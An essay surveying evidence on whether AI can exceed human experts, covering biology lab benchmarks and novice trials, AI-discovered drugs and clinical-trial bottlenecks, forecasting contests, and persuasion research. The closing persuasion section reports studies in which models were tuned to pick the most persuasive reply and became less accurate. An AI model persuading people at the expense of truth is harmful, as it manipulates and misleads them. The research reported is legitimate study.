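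*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming: writing code for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, designing the pieces, and solving a biosecurity problem with no published method. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience averaged 20%, 33% and 22% on the three tasks. Every agent that attempted the tasks beat the median expert, and two models had perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs.

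The experts could probably have done better here too. They had at most five hours per task, used nearly all of it on average, and earned $200 for each task they finished. Some of their mistakes were in the programming rather than the biology.

The DNA design task has little room left to measure progress. In Reflection AI's tests, three open models solved it on every attempt, though it has only ten targets. Agents did worst on the problem with no published method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models know established methods well but are worse at conceptual leaps. That is plausible, but one task is weak evidence.

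They also tried the code from an older model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot. A human assistant described the set-up, sent photographs and passed error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three experiments produced DNA with the right sequence. The person still had to prepare the equipment, but the robot did the skilled pipetting.

Agents have more trouble deciding which experiment to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees what the laboratory knew at the time and must commit to a next step. The best two of five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge but had failed to apply it.

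The marking criteria are based on what the laboratory decided. Another good laboratory might have decided differently, so the ceiling is probably below 100%. An agent that proposed a better experiment would lose marks for it. Giving the same records to several experienced teams would show how often they agree.

Real laboratory data is also messier than the data in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data, because benchmarks built from published figures can miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

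### The tacit-knowledge argument

One possible reason is tacit knowledge, meaning skills and insights that are hard to describe or teach. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which can't be gained by reading the entire internet. A stronger version of this argument is that AI could never surpass an experienced biologist, because so much of the biologist's knowledge is manual skill or can't be written down.

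In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory, from "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could put into words but usually haven't. They estimate that a beginner learns manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years.

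A language model has no hands, which limits what it can do alone, but a robot or a human assistant can do the physical work. Experts' unwritten judgement is harder to replace, though AI may be able to learn it without a written account. People can't fully explain how they recognise a face, yet programs learned to do it from labelled photographs. A model could similarly learn to spot unhealthy cells from images paired with records of what later happened to the cells. Somebody would have to collect those images, so the obstacle is a shortage of data. Either bottleneck could keep AI below expert level for years without setting a ceiling on its ability.

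Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until July 2026, questions how much expertise is really tacit. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, reports that scientists tend to overestimate three things:

- their own abilities
- how far they agree with each other on supposedly uncontroversial topics
- how difficult it is to put their knowledge into a form others can use

He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, while calling its true extent an open empirical question.

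He gives no figures for these findings, and only the third directly answers the argument. If scientists overrate themselves, human level is lower than they believe, but most of their ability might still come from skills they can't describe. If they disagree more than they realise, this mainly makes the answer keys less reliable in tests based on expert consensus.

The test results partly support Donoughe. Many of the questions draw on practical know-how that rarely appears in textbooks, and models answer them better than most experts do. But if part of a biologist's skill can't be put into words, a written test can't show whether AI has it.

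### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

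The participants had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that scientists use to deliver genes. The participants got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks.

Five people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone, and four (5.2%) with AI as well. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people worse at the task. It also can't rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

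Other measures favoured AI slightly. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The cell culture result counts against the tacit-knowledge argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye. More than half of the novices succeeded without a mentor or AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching a demonstration can replace some of the mentoring.

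#### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people in the AI group had failed at assembling DNA. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The 77 people ended up as follows:

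- 17 never requested materials
- 27 used the wrong pieces
- 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method
- 17 made the right choices but failed at the bench
- 12 succeeded

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, because it included anyone who had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones. By that count, the success rate at the bench was 12 in 56, or 21%. Among the 29 who used the right pieces and method, it was 41%. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, wrong choices on the computer stopped more people than failure at the bench did.

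Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice and handled badly written questions less well than the 2026 models, which no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models have therefore at least partly removed this part of the limit.

Users can also limit what AI achieves. Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial of novices therefore measures how much AI helps them, which can be far less than what the AI can do.

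A laboratory trial with 2026 models would show how much the better advice helps, but the newer human study in Reflection AI's report involved only planning, with no laboratory work. In that study, 20 novices tried to plan a difficult virology project using one of two recent models, and 17 scored zero. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

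### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
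| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The error Donoughe describes, exaggerating how much of their skill is tacit, would have made virologists the most pessimistic about untrained people, but they were the most optimistic. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

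After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, AI already matched such a team.

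The two errors are compatible because answering a troubleshooting question is a different task from getting a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work. They also show that an expert's impression of AI's limits is weak evidence without a measurement to support it.

### Measuring beyond the best human

Once AI surpasses the experts' knowledge, they can no longer write a reliable answer key. Donoughe suggests having AI predict the results of original experiments, then checking its predictions against those results. If the results are unpublished, the model can't have learned them from the literature.

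*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a small test called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results they had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then gives the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

Such a test can measure headroom above human level. Suppose experienced biologists predict 60% of results correctly and a model predicts 75%. If the experiments give a misleading result 10% of the time, someone who knew the truth about every hypothesis would score 90%. The model has covered half the distance from the biologists' score to that ceiling. Researchers could check the 10% figure by repeating the experiments. If it is right, two independent runs should agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The ceiling would be lower if the background left out something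 that affects the outcome.

Twenty-one results are too few for a calculation like this. A model that got 15 right would score 71%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. And if 15 of the hypotheses were correct, answering "yes" every time would also score 71%.

Predictions also cover only part of what scientists do. Donoughe points out that they can't test the value of a new idea, theory or research direction, which usually becomes clear much later. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, which Turner also describes, comes a little closer to testing this. A model must invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, and the benchmark measures the method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and grades its novelty separately. This works for ideas that immediately improve predictions.

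Many important ideas don't look promising at first. In 1993 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica described odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a salt-loving microbe. They turned out to be part of a microbial immune system, which other scientists adapted into the CRISPR gene-editing tool almost 20 years later. Someone scoring research proposals in 1993 would have had little reason to rate a study of these sequences highly.

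## From better predictions to treatments

Biologists took almost 20 years to get from Mojica's odd sequences to a gene-editing tool. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) argues that better researchers could make discoveries like this much sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, predicts that powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

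Most of the objections concern how fast biology can progress rather than how capable AI can become. Even if a prediction is perfect, someone still has to make a treatment and test it in people before anyone is cured.

### Amodei's estimate

Amodei argues that more intelligence brings diminishing returns once something else is in short supply, just as training more pilots does little for an air force with no spare planes. In biology, he names three main limits: data, the speed of the physical world, and the complexity of living things, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Rules on clinical trials cause further delay later.

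He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would design experiments and direct robots and people to carry them out, so it could collect missing data as well as analyse what exists. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
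2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. This suggests that talent is scarcer than money or laboratory time.
3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many teams could work at once.
4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time.

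The second step is the weakest, because it relies on hindsight. We remember the neglected ideas that turned out to matter, and forget those that looked just as promising and led nowhere. For CRISPR, biologists also had to find out what the sequences did, partly by infecting bacteria with viruses, so a cleverer researcher might have saved many of the 20 years, but not all.

New tools must also lead to treatments, which need trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so measuring their benefit takes a huge study. The COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks a few tries at about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast. The forecast depends heavily on that figure, since three tries in a row take three years at one year each but 24 years at eight years each.

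### What more intelligence can't hurry

A 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that cancer research has nothing like the public databases AlphaFold learned from. The word "cancer" also covers more than 200 diseases. Simulation can't yet make up for the missing data. Weather models start from equations that describe the atmosphere, but nobody can even list everything a human body contains.

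Amodei could answer that his AI would run the missing experiments itself. How much that would help depends on how fast the experiments can go. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei published by Asimov Press, Niko McCarty looks for experiments that biologists could speed up. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Part of that time is spent waiting for *E. coli* to grow, which divides every 20 minutes. Another species of bacteria, from a salt marsh, divides every 9.4 minutes, and McCarty estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast would save a day or two.

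Cheaper materials would let biologists run more experiments. A gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300 at ten cents each. The price per letter fell 200-fold after 2000 but has not fallen since 2020.

Removing any one of these bottlenecks has a modest effect. Cutting a day or two from a week's work makes it 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Other delays come from the organisms themselves. Human cells divide only about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

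Semafor is more hopeful, and describes humanoid robots keeping every laboratory running day and night. A laboratory that works 168 hours a week instead of 40 could do its manual work about four times as fast, though its cells would grow no faster. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology, where people constantly make small decisions based on faint signals. McCarty gives the example of a laboratory that spent six months on a failing project before discovering that a rubber gasket was leaking a chemical into its cell cultures. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film.

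Better organisation would shorten some delays more than greater intelligence would. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a company founded on the idea that AI will accelerate drug discovery. Its speed-up came from an animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one-in-four chance of breast cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), an essay in The Atlantic, she accepts that AI will help medical research but argues that cancer research faces limits that chess and programming don't, including clinical trials, finite data and the ethics of experimenting on people. She would rather wait longer for a cure if a slower pace gave society time to adapt. The ethical limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor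 also stress, affect how fast biology could go, though her preference for waiting doesn't.

All this assumes that AI keeps improving. *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026) considers what would happen if AI levelled off with roughly today's mix of abilities. It separates research tasks that AI might make 10 or 100 times faster from those it would speed up only a bit, such as designing new kinds of experiment and understanding concepts. That division fits the LabBench results, in which agents rarely chose the right next experiment.

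The tasks that AI speeds up least would soon take up most of a project's time. Suppose half of the time now goes on reading, coding and analysis, and the other half on design and thinking. If AI makes the first half 100 times as fast and the second half 1.2 times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.4 times as fast. If AI made the first half only ten times as fast, the project would still go about 2.1 times as fast.

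### Faster discovery or fewer failures

The same arithmetic applies to drugs. The Next Web (2026) reports that developing one takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four to discover a molecule and eight for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it saves 3.6 years and the total falls to 8.4. Development is then about 1.4 times faster, and even instant discovery would make it only 1.5 times faster. The Next Web puts the saving in early discovery at 30 to 40%, which in this example would be 1.2 to 1.6 years.

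Reducing failures could do more than speeding up development. According to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), 9 to 14% of the drug candidates that enter trials reach approval. If AI doubled that share, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many approved drugs, even if each still took 12 years to develop.

It also matters which phase drugs fail in. Phase 1 mainly checks that a drug is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group. The table shows how 100 candidates would fare with invented but realistic success rates of 50%, 40% and 60% for the three phases, and then with the rate raised in one phase at a time.

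| | Enter Phase 2 | Enter Phase 3 | Approved | Phase 2 trials per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 50 | 20 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 88% | 88 | 35 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Phase 2 success rises to 80% | 50 | 40 | 24 | 2.1 |

Both improvements produce many more drugs from 100 candidates. But better Phase 1 results do this by sending more candidates into Phase 2, which needs more patients and money, and each approved drug still requires four Phase 2 trials. Better Phase 2 results reduce that number to two.

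In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes a paper he co-wrote in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the largest effect. Yet much AI work focuses on finding molecules, because data for that are plentiful.

More molecules could even make trials harder to run, because drug programmes for the same target compete for the same patients. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one toll booth, where a faster car doesn't help. He cites the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets.

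#### Why Phase 2 is hard to predict

A drug can do exactly what its designers intended and still fail. Suppose researchers believe that a protein causes a lung disease, and AI designs a molecule that blocks it safely and completely. If the protein is only a by-product of the disease, patients won't improve. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* distinguishes Phase 1, which mostly tests properties of the molecule, from Phase 2, which tests the hypothesis about the disease.

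Drug candidates have usually passed tests in cells and animals before they enter trials, so the failures that follow have causes those tests missed. To raise Phase 2 success from 40% to 60%, researchers would need a new test that lets through 90% of the drugs that would succeed and only 40% of the others. A virtual cell might provide part of such a test, but the test would also have to predict what happens in a whole patient.

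Even perfect selection of drugs wouldn't raise the success rate of trials to 100%. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of a certain size. If every drug worked exactly that well, one trial in five would still fail by chance, which would cap the success rate at 80%. Larger trials or more effective drugs would raise that ceiling.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

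The most cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, who examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages:

| Phase | Succeeded | Rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 40–65% |
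| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | About 40% |

The Phase 1 result is good even allowing for the small sample, but AI may not account for all of it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Comparing drugs from these programmes with conventional drugs for the same targets would show how much AI contributed.

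Ten results are too few to say much about Phase 2. If AI had raised the true success rate to 60%, four or fewer successes in ten would still happen about 17% of the time. So the figures don't show that AI has failed to help, but they give no sign that it has helped either.

Later evidence is mixed. A 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, quoted by IntuitionLabs, reports that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase 2 at similar rates to other drugs. IQVIA (2026), a drug-industry analytics company, sees evidence that AI has improved success rates at small biotech companies, though not the overall speed or efficiency of development. But that improvement could come from Phase 1 alone, and companies built around AI may also choose different diseases and targets. So there is no convincing evidence yet that AI has reduced failure in Phase 2.

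Individual drugs have failed for familiar reasons. Fortune (2025) reports that a drug from the AI company Recursion, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, which designs drugs with software, stopped developing one of its drugs after two treatment-related deaths.

Transformer reports that no AI-discovered drug, or at least none labelled as such, has reached the market. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) add in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that very few have got beyond Phase 2, although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. A personalised cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, which uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, recently met its goals in a Phase 3 trial. Transformer considers it a huge stretch to say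 that AI discovered the vaccine, because its development began years before today's AI models existed.

#### Rentosertib

The clearest test so far is rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico's software analysed tissue from patients, identified a protein called TNIK as a new target, and generated molecules to block it. Discovery took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years.

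The first human trial began in 2021. A Phase 2a trial involved 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Patients tolerated the drug well, and their breathing improved more at higher doses. The treatment lasted only 12 weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about long-term benefit.

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that Insilico registered a 320-patient Phase 3 trial in July 2026. According to Insilico's September 2026 announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the first patient received a dose on September 9, and the lead investigator estimates that approval will take three to four years if things go well. That would put approval eight or nine years after the first human trial. AI would have saved about three years out of 13, a speed-up of 1.3, close to the invented example.

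Rentosertib is still a more informative test than most AI-discovered drugs, because AI chose its target as well as its molecule. If it succeeds, an AI-generated hypothesis about a disease will have proved correct. But one success wouldn't show that AI chooses targets better than people do, since conventional drugs often pass Phase 3 too.

### How long a disease takes to show

Recruitment, regulation and poor animal models all slow drug development. They are bottlenecks rather than ceilings because people can change them, though some may last for decades. Hospitals can open more trial sites. Regulators can review results faster, and Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines could have won approval in about two months instead of nine. Tests on human tissue might predict a drug's effects better than tests on mice.

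More effective drugs would also make it easier to recruit enough patients for a trial, as Amodei says. Suppose half of the patients with a certain cancer survive for five years. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to reliably detect an improvement to 55%, but only about 20 in each group to detect an improvement to 90%.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer's essay that raising the odds that a drug works doesn't make it faster to prove that it does. If the trial measures survival at five years, researchers must wait five years after the last patient joins, whether they have 40 patients or 3,200. They can stop early only if the difference between treated and untreated patients shows sooner, which depends partly on how fast untreated patients get worse. COVID was an easy case because people fell ill within days of infection and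 the virus was spreading quickly.

A trial can sometimes enrol more people instead of running longer, even when it tests a drug for ageing. Suppose 2% of 70-year-olds die each year and a new drug immediately halves that rate. With 10,000 people in each group, about 200 would die in the first year without the drug and 100 with it. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the trial would not need to follow participants for decades.

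That works only if the drug acts quickly. If people have to start taking it at 50 to prevent an illness at 70, a direct test takes 20 years, no matter how many people join or how intelligent the researchers are. This may be a real ceiling on how fast anyone can learn whether such a drug works if they look only at the final outcome.

More information could raise that ceiling, as it did for the coin. Researchers might find a biomarker (a measurable early sign, such as a protein in the blood) that shows whether the drug is working. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers may be what research on ageing needs most. Transformer objects that this is circular, because proving that a biomarker predicts illness requires human trials, which would still run at today's pace.

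The objection is partly right. Blood samples from people whom researchers have already followed for decades can show which early signs predict illness, without another long wait. But they can't show that a new drug that improves one of those signs also prevents the illness. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death, but a trial found that more patients died with the drugs than without them.

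## How ceiling claims fared in forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

Forecasting, persuasion and mathematics are better fields than medicine for checking claims about AI's limits, because results come sooner. A claim about treatments may not be tested in a trial for many years. In forecasting, AI has caught up with professionals but not clearly passed them. In persuasion, it has passed them, though at a different task from the one in the best-known prediction. In mathematics and computing, it has broken limits that experts had trusted for decades.

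### Forecasting: level with the professionals

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think trained people are already near the limit. They were referring particularly to teams of people with simple automated tools.

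The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI bots with ten professional forecasters (Pros) since 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 comparison. The Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. Metaculus combined their answers into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

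For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, the bots would typically have given a 57% chance to an outcome the Pros gave 70%.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the record up to date:

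| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last margin is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, and it is wide enough that either side could have a real lead of several points. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance. The last two rows are consistent with either the start of a plateau at human level or a steady climb.

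The Pros still looked better as individuals. In summer, four of the ten beat every bot, compared with nine in spring. A larger team of bots didn't help; all 274 together scored −12.08.

How well AI does also depends on which people it competes against. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. This put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but below the middle of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

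#### The second comparison, and its old human scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction platforms, where people forecast events or bet on them. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi ranked slightly above the superforecasters. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

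The human scores are old, though. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had an answer by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is chiefly about teams.

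On the market questions, forecasters also see the market's own estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that submitting this estimate unchanged would score 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own baseline models typically score 68.1 with the market estimate and 51.5 without it.

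Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system can therefore come close to superforecasters on these questions mostly by staying close to the market.

#### Trading profits

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), two founders with products to sell report making a lot of money from AI forecasts. One says that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The other says that an AI was beating the stock market by 25%, which could be luck.

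Even if the figures are right, they don't show that AI forecasts are more accurate than the best people's. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 55%. Anyone who spots this and buys makes 5 cents per contract on average. A person with time to find two such contracts a week will earn far less than an equally accurate bot that finds 200.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives this speed as one explanation for the profits. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

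#### Why a tie doesn't settle it

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" is premature, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and a tie is consistent with that.

A tie doesn't confirm their explanation either, because AI should catch up with people whether or not people are near the limit. It should then level off if they are, and keep improving if there is plenty of headroom. Alexander expects the evidence to start to favor one explanation within a year of July 2026, and to be decisive within two.

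Given the spread of Metaculus scores in spring 2026, a season of about 100 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true AI lead of five points over the Pros. With a lead that size, the bots would typically give 63% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 650 questions, or six or seven seasons. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said how large a lead would be meaningful, so both sides should agree on a number before the results come in.

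The questions would also have to match the prediction. Metaculus includes car deliveries, petrol prices and global temperatures along with elections and wars, and bots could lead overall by being better at the economic questions. Recording what tools the people used would also help. de Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If bots beat people who were using AI, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't reply that AI would have helped the people too.

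#### How much headroom forecasting might have

The scoring formula puts an upper bound on the headroom. If the Pros typically give 70% to what actually happens, someone who always knew the outcome would score about 36 points against them. The ceiling for forecasters with public information must be between 0 and 36 points, but nobody has measured it.

One argument for a low ceiling in forecasting comes from a 2010 study of predictions about American football games and film takings. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* reports that prediction markets in the study had only 3 to 6% less error than simple statistical models, but argues that sport is a poor guide to geopolitics because leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for example with salary caps. On Metaculus, Pro forecasters improve on simple guesses by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the 0.04-point improvement from prediction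 markets in the football study.

The essay then makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster could be, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, this forecaster would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate. The analogies don't measure anything about world events, and the conversions between scales are approximate. But they show that a forecaster well above human level might still look unimpressive on any single question.

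De Neufville doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that AI is close to them and still has room to improve. For example, bots can't read some web pages that people can, and they sometimes misapply the rules of probability. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he may have an interest in this conclusion, but such faults are still evidence of headroom. If a bot matches the Pros without some of the information they have, it should do better once it gets that information.

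Metaculus could also look for headroom by averaging the bot and Pro teams' existing forecasts. If the teams make different mistakes, the average should beat both, which would show that neither had reached the ceiling. If the average did no better, both teams might be near the ceiling or share the same blind spots.

### Persuasion: a lead over experts, at a different task

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argue that earlier tests were too easy because participants only had to say whether they believed something or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

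Much of the later evidence comes from Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and various colleagues. At first it seemed to show a plateau. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models' advantage seemed to come simply from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little to gain once a model does both reliably.

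The plateau applied to single written messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and in the experiment with a one-month follow-up, more than a third of the effect remained.

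The study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | +1.6 points |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction | +2.3 points |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 points |

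The second row shows how AI can practise persuasion. The researchers trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, using 56,283 conversations and the change in each person's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade best. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

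Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points in a direct comparison because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. A curve of persuasion against model size alone would therefore have missed most of the available improvement.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a ceiling on persuasion depends on whether the persuader has to tell the truth.

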